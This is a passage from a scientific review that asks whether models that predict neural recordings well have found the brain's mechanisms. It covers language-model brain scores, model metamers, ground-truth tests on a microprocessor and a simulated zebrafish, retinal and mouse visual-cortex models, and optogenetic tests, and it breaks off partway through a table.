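Other researchers have found a weaker connection or none. Conwell and colleagues found no correlation between effective dimensionality and scores across trained networks of many architectures. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that architecture itself affects effective dimensionality, so comparisons are only meaningful between similar networks. They add that Conwell and colleagues mixed variation between features with variation across positions in the image. An earlier paper, *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing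 Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), tested the raw number of features instead and found a modest correlation with scores in V4 and no significant correlation in inferior temporal cortex.

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, offer a theory that explains why dimensionality alone may not be enough. They write the prediction error as a sum over the directions in which the features vary:

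error = W₁E₁ + W₂E₂ + …

W is the share of the neural responses that lies along a direction, and E measures how much of that share the regression still fails to predict. The more the features vary along that direction, the faster E falls with more training data. A model therefore predicts well when the neural responses lie mostly along its high-variance directions. Having many such directions helps, but it also matters which directions they are.

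To separate the two, Canatar and colleagues combined the E values of a trained network with the W values of an untrained one, and vice versa. For inferior temporal cortex, the error was low whenever the W values came from the trained network. Training had therefore improved the score by aligning the features with the brain's responses rather than by spreading their variance over more directions. This is some evidence that scores reflect a real similarity between features and responses, although that similarity does not explain how either arises.

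Researchers can partly correct for surplus features by also scoring in the reverse direction. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* predicts each unit of the model from the neurons. A network with thousands of features that have no counterpart in the recordings could still predict the neurons well, but the neurons would predict those features badly. But a low reverse score is ambiguous, because the missing counterparts may be in neurons that nobody recorded.

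Features can also change while a network's behaviour stays nearly the same. Huang and colleagues altered the weights of a trained vision network in directions that hardly affected its outputs, to make its predictions of the monkey recordings better or worse. Its score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, a wider range than they found across seven architectures, while its top label stayed the same on at least 94 per cent of images. On images and recording sites they hadn't used to make these changes, the range shrank to 0.039. Ordinary training may never produce networks like these. But if two networks give almost the same answers and have different brain scores, the score can't be evidence about the task alone.

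### Language models and brain recordings

The biggest dispute over prediction scores concerns language. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. Features from GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, explained all the explainable variance in one of the three sets. Models that were better at predicting words were also better at predicting brain activity, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain also predicts upcoming words. Untrained models also predicted brain activity surprisingly well.

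*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) and a later paper by Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences in a scanner, which took one scan per sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both. Brain activity a few seconds apart tends to be similar for reasons that may have nothing to do with language, so part of the response to a test sentence can be predicted from the responses to its neighbours in the training set.

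To see how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained no words, only which sentences were close together in the same passage. When they assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, this model did at least as well as GPT2-XL and accounted for over 80 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. When they held out whole passages, GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero. Among models that process words in context, those that were better at next-word prediction no longer had better brain scores.

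Simple features explained much of the remaining score. The researchers estimated their share by checking how much a language model adds to them. For example, if simple features explain 8 per cent of the variance, a language model 5 per cent, and both together 9 per cent, then the language model adds only one point. The simple features account for the other four-fifths of its score. Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages and reported these shares for the two experiments in the main dataset:

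| Simple features | Model | Share of its score, experiment 1 | Share of its score, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | Untrained GPT2-XL | 98% | 100% |
| Sentence length and position | Trained GPT2-XL | 39% | 61% |
| The same, plus fixed word meanings | Trained GPT2-XL | 81% | 90% |
| The same, plus word senses and syntax | Trained GPT2-XL | 90% | 98% |

"Fixed word meanings" are static embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence.

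An untrained network's features can encode a sentence's length and position. GPT2-XL adds a different vector to each word according to its place in the text, so sentences at the same position get similar features even when those vectors are random. Its nonlinear function also turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so summing the outputs for every word in a sentence gives a larger total for a longer sentence.

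These results don't show that the trained model's other features are irrelevant to the brain. Hadidi and colleagues note that in one of the datasets, activity rises from word to word as readers build up the meaning of a sentence, so a feature that encodes only position may predict activity that reflects real language processing. Noisy data and small samples may also put large models at a disadvantage. The criticism doesn't apply to the whole field. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets, only one assigned its data at random, and studies with longer stories and more data often find that better next-word predictors have higher brain scores.

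Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied stricter controls, such as shifting features in time or replacing them with random numbers, to three further datasets. None of 146 comparisons between models and brains passed all of the tests, although an artificial signal planted in the data did. But only 35 of the 414 initial prediction tests gave a positive correlation. The result may therefore reflect how weakly these particular features predicted these recordings more than it reflects language models generally, and Jia draws no general conclusion either.

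Defenders of brain scores have tested some of these doubts. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) found that correlations between language models and brain scans persisted with fewer features and with a different similarity measure. The correlations were also specific to models trained on human language, which suggests that having high-dimensional features is not enough to produce them. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to stop matching brain recordings while still modelling language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that kept the match. The score therefore seems to reflect something in those models that is useful for language. That could still be mostly the meanings of individual words, which would help with both the tasks and the brain predictions.

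*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. Language models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither the unpredictability of the words nor the compression of information across layers explained which layers predicted best. The paper concludes that the match is robust but reveals less about shared computations than researchers had supposed. That reading of the dispute so far seems right to me.

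### Differences that ordinary test stimuli miss

A model that measures only an image's average brightness can't distinguish a chessboard from a grey square with the same average. Stimuli that a model can't distinguish are called model metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, produced them for networks that recognise images or sounds. They adjusted noise step by step until the network's activity at a chosen stage nearly matched its response to, say, a photograph of a dog. Then they asked people what they saw or heard.

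People often couldn't recognise the metamers from late stages at all, although the network still treated them like the originals. Changes to training made the metamers more recognisable to people, but still less so than to the network. The recognisability of a model's metamers was largely unrelated to its performance on standard brain benchmarks.

An encoding model can score well despite such a failure. If a photograph and its metamer produce the same features φ, then w · φ is the same for both, whatever the weights w. An encoding model built on that stage must therefore predict the same response to a photograph of a dog as to its metamer, which people see as noise. This prediction is wrong for any neuron that distinguishes the two, but a test set of ordinary photographs contains no such pair, so the error never lowers the score. Canatar and colleagues mention metamers among several known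 differences between models that predict neural responses about equally well.

Ordinary photographs can reveal other differences between models if researchers look at more than one brain area at a time. *Only Brains Align with Brains* observes that each visual area resembles some areas more than others, and that this pattern is highly stable from person to person. A model of an area should reproduce that area's pattern of resemblances. Even top-ranked models often failed this test, and models with practically equal scores for a single area differed sharply on it.

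### What a score supports

A prediction score supports a claim about one response measure, one set of stimuli and one readout. For example, in the first reading experiment, a penalised linear regression on features from layer 21 of GPT2-XL explained about 3 per cent of the variance in scans of nine people's language areas as they read held-out four-sentence passages. That figure is not corrected for noise.

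Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a model's success generalises only to the population of stimuli from which the test set came, and that predicting new responses from the same people doesn't show that the result holds for others. They also say that explaining a significant amount of variance is a very low bar, since a bad model with many fitted parameters can do it. They recommend comparing several models by the share of explainable variance that each one captures. In the language dispute, the most informative comparison was with a model that used only a sentence's length, position and words.

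## Fitting models to systems whose mechanism is known

In a ground-truth test, researchers fit models to a system whose mechanism is known, so they can check whether the best-scoring model has the mechanism right, which they cannot do with a brain. The known system is also easier to study, because they can usually record every part of it without noise. If a method leads to the wrong conclusion even under these conditions, there is less reason to trust its conclusions about neurons.

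### A microprocessor in place of an animal

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulated copy to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours and recorded every transistor while each game started up.

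Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the circuits that carry it out, such as an adder, and stores the result. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's standard methods would lead anyone towards that description.

In one experiment, Jonas and Kording jammed the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists damage small areas of a brain, and checked whether each game could still draw its first frame. Jamming any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and jamming any of another 186 stopped only one. These 186 belong to simple circuits such as adders, so it would be a mistake to call some of them Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording doubt that the result would generalise to other games.

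Damaging a part is an intervention, and silencing a filter was enough to distinguish the series circuit from the parallel one. But the experimenter who silenced it knew her circuit had two filters, and she controlled the input. Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been far more informative if they had also controlled exactly which code the chip was running.

Their other methods found patterns much like those in brains:

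| Method | What it found | How it misled |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curves | Some transistors' switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel | The five they examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlations | Weak between pairs of transistors, strong across a group of 64 | Real neurons give the same pattern, although the chip's parts interact in a much simpler way |
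| Average activity by region | Rhythms that differed from region to region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality | Registers influence the accumulator, which is true | It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall |
| Dimensionality reduction | Components that follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |
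| Analysis of the wiring | Several types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |

Granger causality analysis tests whether one signal's past improves forecasts of another. Dimensionality reduction summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six signals that vary over time.

These results are only indirect evidence about surrogates, because Jonas and Kording did not rank models of the chip by how well they predicted it. But the results do show that a well-understood machine can produce data that look much like a brain's, and that researchers can draw wrong conclusions even from complete data.

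Jonas and Kording acknowledge the objection that brains differ from chips. They accept that neurons have far more inputs than transistors, that brains do much more in parallel, and that evolution works differently from a design team. But they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small, deterministic and fully accessible.

That reply is only partly convincing, because a simpler system can still be unsuitable for a particular tool. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) gives a more useful standard: a test system must satisfy the tool's assumptions, but it need not work like a brain. She recommends artificial neural networks, whose units work roughly as neurons do. She also prefers networks that nobody understands, because researchers who know the answer in advance may credit a method with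 finding it. Experiments on the network can then test what the method suggests.

### Picking a network out of a line-up

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) ran a test much closer to the practice of ranking models by brain score. They replaced the brain with an artificial network and checked whether they could use the usual scores to identify its architecture from a list of six. The list included three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a network with recurrent connections (CORnet-S), a transformer (ViT-B/32), and MLP-Mixer-B/16, which applies fully connected layers to image patches.

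When the target is a ResNet18, for example, the candidates include a second ResNet18 trained on the same images from different random initial weights. This second network should predict the target best. Han and colleagues recorded the responses of 3,000 units in each layer of the target to 3,200 images of synthetic objects, then used ridge regression to predict each unit's responses from each candidate's layers. The data contained no noise, and the candidates always included the right architecture, which nobody can assume when the target is a brain.

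The right architecture had the highest median correlation for most layers, but a different architecture did for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. Some layers of ResNet18 matched CORnet-S best, so a researcher who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 has recurrent connections. Han and colleagues mention an earlier study that argued for recurrent connections in the visual cortex partly because recurrent networks predicted neurons' responses better.

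They also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which fits no weights. For each network, CKA in effect tabulates how similar the responses to each pair of images are, then measures how closely the two networks' tables agree. The right architecture scored highest for every target they tested, although some others came close. The gap widened when they used all of the target's units instead of 3,000 per layer.

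Photographs and synthetic objects separated the right architecture from the wrong ones better than images of texture and noise did, even in early layers. Brain-Score uses texture and noise images to compare models of the early visual areas V1 and V2. The texture and noise set contained only 135 images, while the others had 3,000 or more, so its small size may explain part of the difference.

Neuroscientists usually want to know the brain's general design, such as whether it uses something like a transformer's attention, and do not expect any candidate model to be exactly right. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three new targets, excluding each target's own architecture from the candidates. With CKA, the two families' average scores did not differ significantly for 7 of the 18 layers of ResNet34, a convolutional network, or for 7 of the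 24 layers of ViT-L/16, a transformer. Scores also varied widely within each family, so a researcher who tested only one or two networks from each could easily have picked the wrong family.

On real recordings from monkeys, the scores of fifteen networks hardly differed, with standard deviations of 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in the inferior temporal cortex. The exception was V1, where the three best models had known properties of V1 built into them.

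The architectures may be equally good, or equally bad, models of the later areas. But AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, which suggests that even a model with exactly the brain's architecture might score no higher than the current ones.

### Better forecasts with invented dynamics

Choosing a model by its score can also lead to the wrong one, even when the right one is among the candidates. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, showed this with a model that is flexible but easy to interpret. It works like a ball rolling through a landscape of hills and valleys while small random shocks push it around. The ball's position represents the hidden state of some neurons and determines how often they fire. A valley is a state in which their activity tends to settle, so the number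 and shape of the valleys describe the mechanism.

Genkin and Engel generated artificial spikes from a known landscape, then fitted a new landscape to those spikes by gradient descent. Partway through, the fitted landscape closely matched the true one, but as the fitting continued, it developed extra features that came from the randomness of the spikes.

The standard remedy is to test every version on held-out data and keep the best. Here the held-out score rose quickly and then stayed nearly flat while the landscape kept changing, so many different landscapes predicted new spikes almost equally well. Because the held-out spikes were also random, chance largely determined which version scored best. The selected landscape was close to the true one for some datasets but had spurious features for others.

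This failure came from a shortage of data, unlike the failure with the two filters, which no amount of recording could distinguish. When Genkin and Engel supplied fresh spikes at every step, as if the recording never ended, the fit recovered the true landscape. The failure persisted with realistic amounts of data.

Their alternative criterion is consistency. They split the data in two and fit a landscape to each half, keeping every intermediate version. The same feature may appear at different steps in the two fits, so they compare versions of equal complexity. They measure complexity by how much structure the landscape gives to the ball's paths. Simple versions from the two halves agree closely, but beyond a certain complexity the versions diverge because the two halves contain different noise. They choose the most complex versions that still agree.

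Genkin and Engel applied the new criterion to recordings from monkeys' visual cortex, where firing alternates irregularly between strong and weak activity. Earlier models had explained this pattern as either abrupt switches between two states or smooth fluctuations, and the data had not shown which was right. The criterion selected a landscape with two valleys, which favours abrupt switching. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* has since used the same approach to study decisions.

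Checking a model's consistency can reveal noise but not an error shared by both halves of the data. For example, fitting a series model to the parallel filters would give the same model from any two recordings, but its wiring would still be wrong.

*Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart et al., 2026) provides a set of simulated tasks for catching such errors. It cites earlier work in which models with invented features often reconstructed neural activity better than models without them. It also describes an error that arises when a model has to infer its inputs as well as the system's dynamics. For example, a circuit might store whether the last pulse it received was positive or negative. A model without memory could reproduce the circuit's activity by inferring an input that holds the activity in place until the next pulse. Its predictions would match the true model's,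 so the recordings alone couldn't reveal the mistake.

### A simulated zebrafish

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) ran the most detailed of these tests in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*. They used a simulator of a larval zebrafish that includes its body, the water around it and a neural circuit based on experiments with real fish. The simulated fish turns and swims to follow moving stripes, as real larvae do.

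The researchers tried to model 36 units in three layers. The first layer, the early pretectum, has eight units that work like the leaky filters:

early(t) = (1 − α) × early(t − 1) + α × visual input(t)

The rate α is 0.01 when the fish rests and 0.002 when it swims, so the units respond less to the visual motion caused by the fish's own tail beats. The second layer, the late pretectum, has 24 units whose activity depends only on the early units' activity at the same moment. Four command units then slowly accumulate the late units' signals and control swimming and turning.

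Lueckmann and colleagues simulated four patterns of motion and recorded 400,000 one-millisecond time steps. They used three patterns for fitting and ordinary testing, and held back the fourth. A model had to predict 256 steps ahead, starting each new step from its own predictions.

They first tested the true circuit as if it were a candidate model. Given the visual input, it was accurate to within rounding error. Without the input, it did worse than a baseline that repeated the last recorded value. The circuit's activity fades when nothing drives it, but the recorded activity persisted because the fish was still watching the stripes. An experimenter who left out the input and ranked models by error would therefore have rejected the correct one.

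All later models received the visual input and a signal showing whether the fish was swimming. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote them as short programs. The system trained each program, scored it on held-out data from the three familiar patterns, and chose which program to revise next, up to a limit of 500. The researchers told the language model that the final test would contain unfamiliar patterns and that it should capture the causal rules. But the score measured only accuracy on familiar patterns, so this search is close to the pure case of premise 2, in which researchers choose a surrogate only for its match.

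Lueckmann and colleagues ran the search twice, the second time with hints about the circuit's structure. Activity runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better throughout the table:

| Error | Best model, no hints | Best model, with hints | Median of top 50, no hints | Median of top 50, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Unfamiliar pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
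| Connectivity (Jacobian) | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
| Impulse response, resting | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Impulse response, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The best model without hints was almost perfect on familiar patterns, but its error was about 2,800 times larger on the unfamiliar one. Its error on that pattern was 0.14, while three-quarters of the top 50 models had errors below 0.024, so choosing the best predictor had selected a model that generalized unusually poorly.

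### Two tests of the mechanism

A Jacobian is a table in which each entry measures how strongly a small change in one unit affects another unit at the next step. If raising unit A by 0.01 raises unit B by 0.002 a step later, the entry for A's effect on B is 0.2. A negative entry means inhibition, and zero means no direct effect over one step.

With 36 units, the table has 1,296 entries. Lueckmann and colleagues computed it for each model and the true circuit, with the visual input and swimming signal set to zero. Sensitivities depend on the current activity, so the team averaged them over 11 states, with all units at 0, then all at 0.1, and so on up to 1. The connectivity error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the model's table and the true circuit's. An error of 8.33 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.23 per entry, and an error of 0.26 to about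 0.007.

In the true circuit, the early units drive the late ones, and the late ones do not affect each other. The best model without hints largely missed the connections from early to late units and instead had recurrent connections among the late units.

The impulse-response test follows a disturbance over time. The experimenters set either one unit to 1 and the rest to 0, or all units to 1, then removed the visual input and let the model run for 256 steps. An early unit that starts at 1 should fall to about 0.37 after 100 steps when the fish is at rest, but only to about 0.82 when it is swimming. When all the units started at 1, the best model without hints oscillated and decayed at the wrong rates. The best model with hints followed the true curves closely.

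The circuit's equations suggest how a model with such wrong connections could predict so well. Suppose a late unit's value is always half of an early unit's, and both values barely change within a millisecond. One model predicts the late unit's next value by halving the early unit's current value, while another copies the late unit's current value. The two models agree at practically every recorded moment, although the first has a connection from the early unit to the late one and the second has a late unit with a memory.

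Distinguishing the two models requires setting the late unit to a value that its input would never produce. In the first model, the late unit returns to half the early unit's value at the next step, while in the second it keeps the value it was set to. Both of Lueckmann and colleagues' tests put the units into such unnatural states. The recordings contained none of these states because the late units always followed the early ones. More recordings of the same kind would therefore not have helped much.

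The program for the best model without hints fits this account. It updates all 36 units with the same kind of formula, which at the start of training keeps about 95 per cent of each unit's previous value. That suits the early and command units, which have memories, but not the late units.

Its failure on the unfamiliar pattern probably has a different cause. Lueckmann and colleagues attribute it to shortcuts, meaning correlations that held for the three familiar patterns but not for the fourth. They also expect a low error on unfamiliar stimuli to be a strong sign that a model has the right mechanism, but their results only partly support this. Without hints, the top 50 had a median error on the unfamiliar pattern below 1 per cent of the range of activity, yet nearly all of them had connectivity errors as bad as the best predictor's. Testing a model on a new stimulus can therefore expose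 a shortcut without showing which units drive which.

### What the structural hints added

The hints included a map showing which early units connect to which late ones, but not how strong each connection is or whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. The best model with hints recovered the signs and relative strengths from the recordings. Its connectivity error was 32 times smaller than that of the best model without hints.

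Besides giving the language model this map, Lueckmann and colleagues described the three layers and specified which visual input drives each early unit. They also told it that swimming switches the early units' dynamics and that the late units do not depend on their own past. They supplied all these hints together, so their results don't show how well the language model would have done with the map alone.

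Some of the improvement also followed directly from the program's structure. The best model's program follows the hints so closely that at most 248 of the 1,296 entries in its Jacobian can differ from zero. That structure rules out recurrent connections among the late units. The model's success with the entries that can differ from zero, and with the decay rates, is better evidence that the fitting recovered some of the mechanism.

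The hints ruled out models that the recordings could not, such as one in which late units remember their own past. With those models excluded, the recordings were enough to determine most of what remained. Directly disturbing the late units could have ruled out the same models without any hints, but such experiments are much harder to do in a real animal.

Even the model with hints differs from the circuit in the calculation inside each unit. The simulator applies one simple formula to each early unit, while the model uses a small neural network with two layers of 128 units. The model does match the circuit on which units affect which, how strongly and for how long.

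The conditions were also favourable, because the circuit is much simpler than a fish's brain. The researchers recorded every unit in the part they were modelling, with hardly any noise, and their wiring map was correct. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) cites work by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar which found that connectivity alone often leaves a network's dynamics undetermined, although recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can determine them. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of their chip, but analysing it did not show them how the chip computes.

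Lueckmann and colleagues recommend using models to predict the activity of downstream neurons from that of sensory neurons, with the wiring diagram as a constraint. In February 2026, they expected the release of a synapse-level wiring diagram for a real larval zebrafish whose brain activity researchers had already recorded. With it, they could try the method on an animal, though they would have no true Jacobian to check the answer against.

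## What predictive models of real neurons have revealed

Nobody knows the true Jacobian of a living brain, so researchers need another way to check whether a model has found the mechanism behind real neurons. Neuroscientists have compared models' internal units with cells left out of the fitting, examined the modelled tissue under an electron microscope, and switched neurons off with light. The models with the best claim to a mechanism all matched recorded responses well and were designed or tested using this sort of evidence.

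### Hidden units that resemble retinal cells

In the retina, photoreceptors detect light and ganglion cells send signals to the brain. Bipolar and amacrine cells, known together as interneurons, lie between them. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) recorded the responses of salamander ganglion cells to 50 minutes of natural images, which jittered to mimic small eye movements. They then fitted a convolutional network to these responses.

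The network had three layers because signals in the retina pass through a strong threshold at three stages: when they leave bipolar cells, when they leave amacrine cells, and when ganglion cells spike. The first two layers each had eight types of unit, repeated across the image. With fewer types, the network predicted less accurately, and adding more types hardly helped. Its predictions for new images came close to the noise ceiling.

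The researchers then compared the units in the first two layers with 43 interneurons recorded in other retinas. They showed the same flickering checkerboard to the cells and the model, and looked for the model unit whose activity correlated most with each cell's. Picking the best of 16 types will produce some high correlations by chance, so as a benchmark they also matched each interneuron with its closest counterpart among the other recorded interneurons. The model units matched the interneurons about as well as other interneurons did, although the network had been trained only on ganglion cells.

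Even with the match, a flexible network can make the same predictions with many different sets of internal units. This is the worry behind premise 1, and Virgili and Marre raise it for retinal models.

In their controls, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting weights developed very similar units. When the researchers increased the number of unit types, the types that resembled real interneurons appeared first. These types also recurred more reliably than the rest in networks fitted to other retinas.

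The controls show that this architecture, trained on these data, repeatedly produces much the same units, but not what units another architecture would produce. As with Genkin and Engel's two halves of the data, agreement between fits can't reveal an error they all share. The recordings from interneurons are stronger evidence because they could have contradicted the model. But most of them came from cells that respond to darkening, and the retina has more than 50 types of interneuron. The researchers doubt that the model's layers correspond directly to bipolar and amacrine cells. A unit can also match a cell's activity but have the wrong connections.

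The network reproduced several effects that neuroscientists had discovered with artificial stimuli. For example, when a moving bar reverses direction, many ganglion cells fire together, and the model's did too, although its training images contained no moving objects. Networks trained on white noise reproduced fewer of these effects. The original network failed to reproduce one effect, a response to objects that move differently from their background, but new networks trained on responses to films of swimming fish did reproduce it. The choice of stimuli therefore determined which parts of the retina's behaviour the model could learn.

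### From a working model to a hypothesis about the circuit

To find out how the network produced these effects, Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated how much each internal unit contributed to the output. They multiplied the unit's activity by the output's average sensitivity to it as the stimulus changed from a grey screen to its final form. The contributions always add up to the response. For example, if an output is ReLU(2a − b) and the stimulus raises a to 3 and b to 1 in proportion, a contributes 6 and b contributes −1, giving an output of 5.

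Maheswaranathan and colleagues used this method to study latency coding, in which ganglion cells respond sooner to stronger flashes. An earlier explanation relied on a delay between two pathways, one that responds to brightening (ON) and one that responds to darkening (OFF). In the network, each pathway produced the effect by itself. A stronger flash increased the delayed inhibition, which cut the excitation short and moved its peak earlier. The researchers then re-examined older experiments on real cells in which a drug had blocked the ON pathway. The OFF pathway still showed latency coding, which is evidence for the mechanism found in the network.

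The method did less well with the response to a missing flash. It pointed to converging pathways with different timing, as the earlier analysis in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019) had. It identified two OFF pathways and one ON pathway, and a reduced model with only these three reproduced the main features of the response. Virgili and Marre report that later work pointed instead to an amacrine cell's weakening synapses.

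The network's design helps explain the error. Its weights are fixed after training, so it can't contain a synapse that weakens with use, and it had to reproduce the timing some other way. The reduced model showed that three pathways are enough to produce the response, but not that the retina uses them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues presented their account as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

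### A twin of the mouse visual cortex

Wang and colleagues built a twin of the mouse visual cortex with much less anatomy in its design than the retinal network, and trained it on much more data. The training data was all natural video, but they tested the twin on photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. The twin needed only 16 minutes of video responses from a new mouse to predict that mouse's responses to the striped patches with a median noise-corrected correlation above 0.55. Models trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour.

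The twin also reproduced the preferences of individual neurons. The researchers measured about 30,000 neurons in three mice and ran the same measurements on the twin. Among the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest orientation tuning, the twin's preferred angle typically differed from the real neuron's by 4 degrees. The twin's accuracy is therefore unlikely to come from simple shortcuts in the training videos. But in the simulated zebrafish, models with wrong connections also did well on unfamiliar stimuli.

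Wang and colleagues' evidence about anatomy comes from MICrONS, a project that recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse and then reconstructed the same piece of cortex from electron microscope images. The twin represents each neuron by its position in the visual field and 512 readout weights. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict anatomy from these weights. It identified which of four visual areas a neuron was in 68 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, and which of 11 cell types it belonged to 32 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for guessing.

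These cell types lie at different depths, and recordings get noisier with depth, so the classifier might have distinguished the types by the noise. Wang and colleagues therefore compared a classifier given only the depth with one given both the depth and the weights, and the second did significantly better.

Since the twin learned only from responses, its weights capture differences in the neurons' responses that correlate with differences in their anatomy. That doesn't mean the twin models the cortical circuit. Its output neurons aren't connected to each other; each takes a weighted sum of features from the shared core. The classifier also had to learn the cell types from anatomists' labels.

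Wang and colleagues report that the digital twin's weights also help predict which neurons form synapses with each other, beyond what the closeness of their branches would explain. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons with similar responses to natural video are more likely to be connected, within and between visual areas. This is a discovery about the circuit, but researchers needed a microscope to find the synapses, which they could not have identified from the twin alone.

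### Inside the twin

In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied the twin's internal units as a physiologist would study neurons. They showed the twin drifting gratings and flowing patterns, and compared its units with recordings from mouse retina and primary visual cortex (V1).

The twin processes video through a stack of convolutional layers, then a recurrent module, then a readout. The early layers contained a large group of units that were strongly active whatever the stimulus, and the retina has no counterpart to this group. The recurrent module was the most similar to V1, scoring 0.53 on an average of four standard similarity measures. The early layers scored between 0.21 and 0.32, the readout 0.38, and the output 0.48.

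When neurons in mouse V1 are arranged by similarity, their response patterns change gradually from one to the next. The units in the digital twin's readout instead formed separate clusters, each drawn almost entirely from a single feature map (one filter repeated across the image). The final weighted sum blended these clusters into a continuous range like the cortex's, but too many of the resulting responses were brief bursts. Bertram and colleagues conclude that the readout predicts accurately by using many specialised features, not by working in a biologically plausible way, and call the model a "partial digital twin".

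Their study covers one model and a limited set of stimuli, and some of their measures are new. A similar arrangement of responses also wouldn't show that the connections are similar. But the result fits Lima and colleagues' finding that twins with nearly equal scores can differ internally.

### Images made to drive chosen neurons

Researchers can also test a twin by using it to control neurons. They adjust a noise image until the twin predicts a strong response from a chosen neuron, then show the image to the animal.

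Walker and colleagues did this in mouse V1 in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). Their synthesised images excited the neurons significantly more than control images did. Many contained complex patterns rather than the simple striped patches that textbooks describe as ideal for V1. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a deep network to synthesise images for monkey V4. These images raised activity at chosen recording sites above the levels that natural images produced. They also had some success in activating one site while keeping others quiet, even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the image.

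This is a harder test than predicting responses to held-out photographs. The search selects images with extreme predicted responses, and a prediction may be extreme because the model is wrong about that image. If the real neuron then responds strongly, the model must be fairly accurate even for images very unlike those used to fit it.

However, the search uses only the relation between image and response. Two models that compute the same function have the same sensitivity to every pixel, so the search takes the same path in both and ends at the same image. For example, the series and parallel filters have the same pulse response. Among all inputs with a given total energy, the one that produces the largest output at a chosen moment is the pulse response played backwards, so both circuits have the same best input. An experimenter who found that input and confirmed that it worked would still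 not know how the filters were connected.

*A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* similarly distinguishes what a neuron encodes from how its circuit does so. Searching a model for the stimuli that most excite a retinal cell shows what the cell encodes, while targeted experiments on identified cell types address the circuit mechanism.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used a predictive model to study V1 neurons whose receptive fields have two parts, one that prefers a fixed pattern and one that tolerates variation. For each neuron, the researchers filled one part with 10,000 random pieces of natural images, kept the other part unchanged, and used the model to predict the responses. This experiment would take far too long in a live mouse. Whether this kind of control already counts as explanation depends on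 what one expects an explanation to provide.

### Switching off part of the circuit

Researchers can test a model's internal connections by disturbing neurons directly and checking whether the model predicts what happens. Optogenetics makes this possible in animals. Researchers make chosen neurons produce light-sensitive channels, then activate or silence those neurons with light.

*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) begins with a ground-truth test on two simulated circuits, each with two areas of 250 spiking neurons. Area A drives area B in both circuits, but B sends signals back to A only in the second. The researchers tuned the circuits so that their ordinary activity was almost the same. In about half the trials both areas became active after a stimulus, and in the rest both stayed quiet.

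They then fitted two kinds of recurrent network to the simulated recordings, with one model neuron for each neuron in the circuit. In the generic network, any neuron could connect to any other with a positive or negative weight. The constrained network used spiking neurons and followed Dale's law, under which each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Its inhibitory neurons could connect only to neurons in their own area, and the fitting favoured sparse connections between areas. Neither network was trained on trials with light.

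The next table shows how far area A's activity in the model is from its activity in the true circuit, with and without simulated light on area B. Lower values are better. Each of the last three rows shows the result with one constraint removed.

| Model | One-way circuit, no light | One-way circuit, light | Two-way circuit, no light | Two-way circuit, light |
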